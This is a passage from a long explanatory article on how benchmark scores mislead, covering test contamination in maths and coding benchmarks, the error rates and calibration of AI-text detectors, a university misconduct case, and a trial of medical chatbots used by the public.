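The right second dataset depends on what researchers want to find out. To learn whether repeated testing has inflated a score, they have to write new questions about the same kind of text, using the same procedure. To measure how much the score falls on reviews, they should keep the procedure and change only the text. A low score on an existing dataset such as Natural Questions could have several causes, because its questions, passages and layout all differ from SQuAD's. A high score is weak evidence that a system doesn't rely on shortcuts unless someone has checked that those shortcuts fail on the new dataset. Researchers can use a challenge set to test for shortcuts they already know about.

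A company that wants a model to answer questions about its product reviews can skip most of these comparisons and test the model on a labeled sample of its own questions. By the formula above, about 740 independent questions are enough to measure one finished model to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 2,050 to within 3. The result would hold for those reviews and that model, provided none of the questions had appeared in the model's training data.

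## School mathematics and programming: test problems already seen in training

Developers who tested their systems on SQuAD never saw its test questions, but the problems and answers of many later tests are on the public web, where companies also collect text to train large language models. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right answer because the problem was in its training data, so its score is a poor guide to how well it will do on new problems.

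### How test problems reach the training data

Researchers publish benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, and people copy the problems into code repositories, papers and discussions of solutions. A developer who gathers web pages in bulk for training can pick up these copies unintentionally. Other problems were public before they were used in a test. The tasks in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, come from open-source projects whose code many developers use for training.

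A model can memorise the answer to a test problem during training, before anyone tests the model. This differs from adaptive overfitting, which takes many attempts because researchers learn about the hidden answers only through scores.

How much a model gains depends on how good it already is. Suppose it would solve a share a of problems it has never seen, and has memorised a random share m of the test. Its score is then

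m + (1 − m)a

which is m(1 − a) too high. If it has memorised 20% of the test, a model that can solve half of all new problems gains 10 points, but one that can solve 95% gains only 1 point.

### GSM1k: new problems of the same difficulty

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with 1,319 reserved for testing. A typical problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%.

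To find out whether such scores came from memory, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, repeated the approach that Miller and colleagues had used for SQuAD. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, without any help from language models, and matched its difficulty to GSM8K's in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of calculations in each GSM8K problem and asked for new problems with the same spread, showing each writer three GSM8K examples of the right length.
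2. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded it if the answers differed. After this step and a quality audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained.
3. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, which can make them harder for models. The team removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched, leaving 1,205.

Two tests compared GSM1k with GSM8K. In the first, people who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the second, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

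Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.6 points between two sets of this size. A consistent drop across a family is therefore better evidence than a small drop in one model.

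Models with large drops had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers think the second is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. By the formula above, memory would barely raise the score of a model that can solve 95% of new problems, so GSM1k could hardly have detected contamination in the strongest models.

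### GSM-Symbolic: the same problems with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

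These are the results for six of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination might explain the drops in the middle column. They also claim, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

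A score on 100 problems is too imprecise to support much of this, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an article on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference. If a model solves each problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.88 and n = 100, that is 3.2 points. Luck could easily move its original score by 6 points, about the same as its 5.9-point drop.

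The new problems may also have been harder. The article examines a template made from a problem about a child with 62 toys. The template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From each model's error rate in addition, the article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's overall drop, although it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b the gap was under one point.

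Mirzadeh and colleagues reply with a test in which the drops are significant for most of the models they examined. But the test compares the 50 new scores with the original score as if chance had not affected the original. They concede that the results are not significant under the article's assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and used a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. If p is the chance of a right answer, their equation is

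log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + difficulty of the template + effect of being a new version

The last term was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The researchers also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers. When they added a measure of number size to the equation, the term was no longer significant for four of those eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and let the computer do the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

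A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop. Most of the models did worse on the new versions, but they all answered the same problems, so larger numbers in those problems could have lowered many scores at once. GSM-Symbolic is fair evidence that a few small models relied on the original problems, but weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

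The much larger drops on GSM-NoOp need another explanation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the website LessWrong, tested GPT-4o and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the post used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the 117 remaining problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, no more than chance would explain.

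GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so the result is due more to the clauses than to progress since 2024. The result doesn't settle the dispute about the original problems. The kiwi problem is hardly ambiguous, because a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi. GPT-5.5 may also have kept mainly clauses that language models easily ignore, and when Claude Opus checked the same clauses, the two models' judgments often differed.

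### Detecting contamination

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic test for contamination indirectly, by checking whether scores drop. Several other methods exist, and each can miss contamination or indicate it where there is none.

| Method | Sign of contamination | How it can miss contamination | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training text contains long runs of words from a test problem | A paraphrase or translation shares few such runs | Common phrases and quotations match too |
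| Likelihood | The model gives the exact wording an unusually high probability | The model learned the solution but not the wording | The wording is easy to predict anyway |
| Reworded problems | The score falls when details change | The model memorised a method that still works | The new versions are harder |
| Later problems | The score falls on problems written after training | The new problems resemble old ones | Problems became harder over time |

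Only someone with access to the training data can check it for text that overlaps with test problems. Zhang and colleagues note that developers commonly use this check to remove test problems before training, and that some also remove text with a similar meaning.

The likelihood method requires only the probabilities that a model gives to each piece of text. For a problem of c characters, divided into pieces x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

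(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier pieces)

Dividing by c makes long and short problems comparable. Among the models Zhang and colleagues examined, a higher likelihood for the GSM8K test set tended to go with a larger drop on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 because some models did not fit this pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have exposed it to GSM8K's solutions without the wording of the problems. The Llemma models had high likelihoods but almost no drop. Their training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, so a small leak does not necessarily raise a score noticeably.

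Rewording can make a model perform worse for reasons unrelated to memorization. When Długosz and colleagues changed the wording and layout of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B did much worse and often returned no answer, probably because the format was unfamiliar.

Comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training ended avoids the need to reword problems. But it requires a reliable date for the end of training, and developers often continue to train a model after its main training run. Training dates can also help compare the difficulty of two problem sets. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on GSM8K and the newer GSM1k, which supports the claim that GSM1k is not harder.

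### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and remembered fixes

Asking a model to recite a test problem is more direct. OpenAI did this in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. Each task gives a model the code of a Python project and a problem that a user reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model has to change the code to fix the problem. A scoring program then runs tests that the model never sees, most of which the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix. The changed code must pass all of them.

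The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contained many unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 engineers took part. Epoch estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still faulty.

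The real share turned out to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test only worked if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that no one could have known from the description.
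- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, where faults were most likely. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The other 362 tasks may also have faults. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept some solutions, but they might also accept incorrect ones.

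OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only", but the description didn't. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this option around that time. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

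OpenAI looked for more evidence by having GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. All three produced details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 produced the original fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked whether it had done so. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

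This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many each had seen, so nobody can subtract the effect from their scores. A model that remembered a fix might have solved the task without it. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but it also reported its own model's contamination and stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

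### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had again audited the tasks.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed their own opinions before they could see the automatic analysis, but it may still have influenced their final answers. Both counts exclude any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

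If the tests for the 200 broken tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above 72.6%. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. One reason is that broken tests can also be too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed some unstated requirements or remembered them from training.

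Restricting access to a benchmark does not prevent such faults. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The update included a corrected version of the hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems instead of 50. Secrecy reduces the risk that models train on the problems, but it also means that few outside mathematicians can check them. As with CoNLL-2003, some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

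### How the two errors combine

Memorised problems raise a score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. Suppose a model can solve a share a of sound tasks it has never seen, has memorised a share m of all tasks, and faces a benchmark in which a share b of the tests reject every solution except the original fix. If memorised and faulty tasks are spread independently, its score is

m + (1 − m)(1 − b)a

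A memorised fix passes even a faulty test, because the programmers wrote the test for that fix. With b at 16.4%, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, three hypothetical models would score as follows:

| | Ability on sound, unseen tasks | Share of tasks memorised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 75.2% |
| Model B | 80% | 30% | 76.8% |
| Model C | 90% | 60% | 90.1% |

Model B is worse than Model A at programming but scores higher. Model C's score matches its ability only because the two errors cancel out. Repairing only the faulty tests would raise Model C's score to 96%, which would overstate its ability.

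### Private and regularly renewed tests

Keeping a test private is the obvious defence against memorisation. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, but they still had to send the problems to companies whose models they could not run themselves. They trusted these companies not to train on the problems, and kept some additional ones unused in case the others leaked. They also committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it.

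Mistakes in test problems are harder to find when the problems are private. Apple had published the GSM-Symbolic problems, so Długosz and colleagues could show that the numbers in them were larger. Outsiders can also look up every faulty SWE-bench task that OpenAI describes and judge for themselves. But nobody outside the original team can check the full set of GSM-NoOp clauses for ambiguity, and the 2026 attempt to recreate them could not settle whether they were ambiguous.

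Replacing the problems regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it is expensive. Only 57 of every 100 problems that people wrote for GSM1k were kept. Scores from different years are also comparable only if the problems are equally difficult, which has to be checked, as it was for GSM1k. Templates can produce endless new problems cheaply, but these are only small variations on the old ones, and a model that has learned the method behind each template will do well on all of them.

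A fixed release date, as with GSM1k, is a reasonable compromise. The problems stay private while people use them to compare models, and outsiders can check them afterwards. But by then, developers and customers may have relied on unchecked scores for a year or more. A benchmark's owner can reduce that risk by paying independent experts to solve the problems under a confidentiality agreement before publishing any scores, and by reporting how many problems the experts rejected.

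## Detecting machine-written text: a score taken as proof

Schools, publishers and websites use AI detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A detector with excellent test results can still be a poor basis for accusing a student, because the student's essay may be nothing like the texts in the test.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Language models tend to choose probable words, so another model can usually predict their text more easily than a person's. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of n words or word pieces, it is

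perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier pieces) )

The perplexity is 5 if the model gives every piece a probability of 1/5, and 50 if it gives every piece 1/50. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also uses burstiness, which Epoch AI describes as how much the predictability varies across the text. Binoculars, a publicly available detector, compares the probabilities that different language models give to the same text.

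Other detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on labelled samples of human and machine writing. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as machine-written and train it on them.

Both methods measure the wording and infer the author from it. A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the page a student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector has no such evidence, so nobody can check its score against a source.

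### Essays by native and non-native writers

The best-known warning about detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

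The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors were reacting to a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT change the word choices:

| Essays | Flagged before the change | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, wording made more like a native speaker's | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, wording simplified | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The first row is the stronger evidence. Detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had edited them, when a program that detects machine writing should have flagged more. ChatGPT had also edited the simplified American essays, so flagging those was not clearly a mistake.

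With 91 essays, one detector's rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of 56 points. But the two groups also differed in age, task and source, and any of these could have contributed. Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, later reported that its detector treated the two groups significantly differently only on texts under 300 words.

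OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023. It caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, according to *AI Correction* (2023). OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a note added to the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

### How many flagged essays are machine-written

A teacher who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay. This is the detector's precision. It depends partly on the base rate b, the share of all essays that are machine-written. If the detector catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones,

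precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written:

| Detector | Machine-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26 | 81 | 24% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, one in six flagged students wrote the essay themselves. The first two rows could describe the same program, with the same threshold, used on two groups of writers. A teacher who learned to trust the program with the first group would be wrong about most of the flagged students in the second.

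An overall rate of 2% can also hide such a group. Suppose that 50 of the 900 human essays come from writers whose false-positive rate is 20%. They receive 10 false flags, and if the other 850 essays receive 8, the total is still 18 out of 900. Fewer than 6% of the honest writers then receive more than half of the false accusations. (Toxicity classifiers caused a similar imbalance between dialects.)

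The base rate is usually a guess, and precision is lower when the true rate is lower, as it was for the complaint finder. If 10 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, only 31% of the better detector's flags would be correct.

### Newer detectors and the texts used to test them

Leading commercial detectors now have much lower error rates in published tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching versions written by four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. An open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of them.

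When a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate on similar texts is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.15%. Half of the passages Jabarian and Imas used were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. But they included no student essays and did not compare native and non-native writers.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 495 human passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. The three products missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which a language model imitated a particular author. These results are good evidence of how the products perform on accomplished writers, who are probably the least like the TOEFL candidates.

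Tests on students' writing are closer to how schools use detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, in which a detector attributes only part of a text to AI. They rose again when the researchers calculated them per applicant instead of per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. If a detector flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who writes four essays without AI has a 3.9% chance of being flagged at least once.

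For non-native writers, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the main weakness of the 2023 comparison. They obtained academic manuscripts from an editing company, each in the author's original version and in a version revised by a professional editor. The author and content were the same in both, so only the style differed. They ran 13 publicly available detectors at their default settings. These are some of the false-positive rates on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

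| Detector | Original manuscript | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same editing made one detector more likely to flag a manuscript and another less likely, so both were responding to style. The rates near 100% probably mean the default thresholds were unsuitable for academic English. One of the researchers works for the editing company, and the study did not include Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin.

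A low false-positive rate is also of little use if the detector hardly ever flags anything. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested Binoculars on passages from mathematical papers. With a threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of human passages, it caught fewer than 1% of those written by leading language models.

### Thresholds carried to new text

Huang and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a newer version than the one Epoch AI used. Its makers report that it catches over 99% of machine-written text while flagging 0.004% of human text, in an evaluation that left out mathematics. At its standard threshold, Pangram caught only 32% of proofs written by leading models, with the text extracted from PDF files. It caught 66% when Huang and colleagues moved the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of 3,000 human passages. The scores still separated many machine-written proofs from human ones,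 but the standard threshold was poorly set for proofs.

In this case the unsuitable threshold let machine-written text through. For another group of writers, a threshold can be too low and produce false accusations. The self-harm classifier had a related problem when it moved from Melbourne to Latrobe with the same threshold. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for Pangram was 0.24 on news articles and 0.002 on restaurant reviews. They chose each threshold on the same passages they used to measure errors, so the error rates at those thresholds may be too low.

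### Why a score of 0.98 need not mean 98%

Many detectors output a number between 0 and 1, which looks like the probability that a machine wrote the text. It is one only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

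ECE = Σₖ (bₖ / n) × | accuracy in group k − average confidence in group k |

Here bₖ is the number of answers in group k and n is the total. Suppose a detector gives 80 answers with an average confidence of 98% and gets 60 right. It gives another 20 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 14 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 23 points in the first group and zero in the second. The first group contains 80% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.8 × 23, or 18.4 points.

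Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured how this error changes on unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on three tasks and tested each version on familiar and new data. They also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single number chosen on familiar data. The figures are ECE in points:

| Familiar data → new data | Familiar | New | New, after temperature scaling |
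|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Questions from Quora → tweets | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| SWAG → a harder successor | 1.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

The adjustment helped least where the error was largest. Training the model to be less certain worked better there, reducing the error to 2.1 points.

Detectors can fail severely on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa as a detector on nine kinds of text, such as news and reviews, and tested it on a tenth. They repeated this with each of the ten kinds held out in turn, scoring 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts in total. The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of those near-certain answers were right. It gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts a score of 0.95 or more, which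 marked them as almost certainly machine-written.

From these figures, about 62% of the texts that scored 0.95 or more were machine-written, in a test where half of all the texts were. If 10% of the texts had been machine-written, the same error rates would give a share of about 15%. Converting a score into a probability of machine authorship therefore requires knowing both how the detector behaves on that kind of text and how much of that text is machine-written.

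This was a research model, so the figures don't apply to Pangram or Turnitin. A detector can also be well calibrated on a benchmark. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports calibration errors of at most 3.3 points on four kinds of text. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which studied Russian text, reports a calibration error of 20 points and a false-positive rate of 31% on one genre left out of training. On another genre, the detector separated human from machine text acceptably but still had a calibration error of 17 points.

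Someone with labelled local texts can recalibrate the scores, but the correction may work less well once the texts change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on a different kind of text model. On text in capital letters, a correction fitted on clean text removed only 63% as much error as one fitted on text in capital letters.

### How Adelphi University read a score of 100%

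In November 2024, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from his support programme for autistic students. Marber (2026), the judge who later heard his case, recounts what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*.

The professor gave the essay a zero and reported the student for using AI. In his report, he cited an "AI-generated score of 100%" from Turnitin and concluded that AI had produced the essay. The student denied this. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

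The academic integrity officer then notified the student that the professor "has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor told the student by email that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision about his report. When the student appealed, the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence.

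Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to clear the student's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also denied the student an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal. She did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate or whether the student had used AI.

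Newsday reported that the university defended Turnitin as reliable and said the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his ten years of experience. A score combined with other evidence is a better basis for a decision than a score alone. But the decision includes no explanation of what the 100% measured. Some detectors output a probability and others estimate how much of a text is machine-written, and neither figure is the chance that an accusation is correct. The two scores of 0% did not prove innocence either, because detectors also miss machine-written text. The detectors disagreed completely about this essay, which was a good reason to investigate further.

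The professor's report also says that the student admitted using Grammarly, which can both correct grammar and generate text. A detection score cannot show whether a student used such a tool in a way the rules forbid.

### Using a flag as a reason to ask questions

A flag can still be useful at the start of an inquiry. In the first row of the base-rate table, it raises the probability of machine authorship from 10% to 83%, and a university would have to question 108 students instead of 1,000. Without a detector, teachers would rely on their own suspicions, which are also sometimes wrong, at a rate nobody has measured. Newsday reported that the essay in the Adelphi case had seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

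The inquiry has to produce new evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay. Take the second row of the table, where 90 of the 270 flagged essays are machine-written. Suppose that 95% of students who wrote their essay can explain it well, and 30% of those who didn't can. The conversations would then divide the flagged students like this:

| | Machine-written | Human | Share machine-written |
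|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the essay well | 27 | 171 | 14% |
| Explains it badly | 63 | 9 | 88% |

Questioning a student about a flagged essay works as a check only if the conversation and the detector tend to be wrong about different students. A student who writes plain English as a second language may be more likely both to trigger the detector and to struggle under questioning. If half of the 180 honest students explained their essays badly, only 41% of all the students who explained theirs badly would have submitted machine-written work. A second detector has the same weakness, because it may react to the same plain wording. In 2023, seven detectors all misclassified the same 18 essays.

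Liang and colleagues strongly caution against using detectors in education, especially on the work of non-native speakers. The false-positive rates behind that advice are out of date for the best products, but being questioned about flagged work still burdens honest students, and that burden would fall mostly on groups with high false-positive rates. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to keep false positives below that rate on the relevant kind of text.

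A university can measure a detector's false-positive rate on essays its own students wrote before ChatGPT. If the detector flags none of 600 such essays, its false-positive rate on them is probably below 0.5%. The university needs a separate sample of the same size for second-language writers, because a few dozen of their essays in a general sample would be too few to estimate their rate well. It should also repeat the test regularly because, as Epoch AI notes, companies can update their detectors without notice.

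## Medical advice from chatbots: exam results taken as a measure of help to patients

Language models can now pass medical licensing exams, and many people ask chatbots about their own symptoms. Exam scores do not measure whether people make better decisions about their health after talking to a model, and a large randomised trial published in 2026 found no such improvement.

### Why exam scores looked like evidence of readiness

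MedQA is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, along with his blood pressure and what a microscope showed in his white blood cells. The model has to choose among five diagnoses. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a random sample of 100 MedQA questions. GPT-5 got 92% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 86%.

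Because of exam results like these, health authorities around the world are examining whether chatbots could be patients' first point of contact, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* Passing a licensing exam is usually a good sign that a person can help patients, because that person has normally also spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, and has practised questioning patients there. A language model can pass the exam without having learned to question patients.

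The exam also leaves out the interview. Someone has already examined the boy, picked out the relevant facts and put them in medical terms, which is much of the work in ordinary practice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched their final diagnosis.

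### A randomised trial with the public

Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute tested chatbots with members of the public. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the trial in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They preregistered the trial, recording their plan before collecting the data, so readers can check whether they changed the outcomes afterwards.

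Reuters (2026) reported that the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. One described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. The 1,298 participants all lived in the UK. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. Participants had to say what condition the person in the scenario might have and what that person should do next, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital.

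On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Hua and colleagues report that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Participants using the models also made no better decisions than the control group, who relied on sources such as online searches or their own judgment, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

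Without the control group, the low figure would have been hard to interpret, because the scenarios might have been difficult and the chatbots still better than the alternatives. Random assignment made the groups similar in other respects, so the comparison is good evidence that the chatbots gave people no large advantage over the sources they would have used anyway, though it cannot rule out a small one.

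### Where the exchange broke down

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants had often given the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models had sometimes produced misleading answers, according to Nature Asia (2026). The University of Oxford also reports that slight changes in a question could lead to very different answers, and that the models often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

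These problems multiply. Suppose that a participant gets the condition right only after giving the model enough information, receiving the right suggestion and picking it out from the others. With invented figures for each step, the results would be:

| | Person gives enough information | Model then suggests the right condition | Person picks it out | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 95% | 50% | 33% |
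| Model with perfect medical knowledge | 70% | 100% | 50% | 35% |
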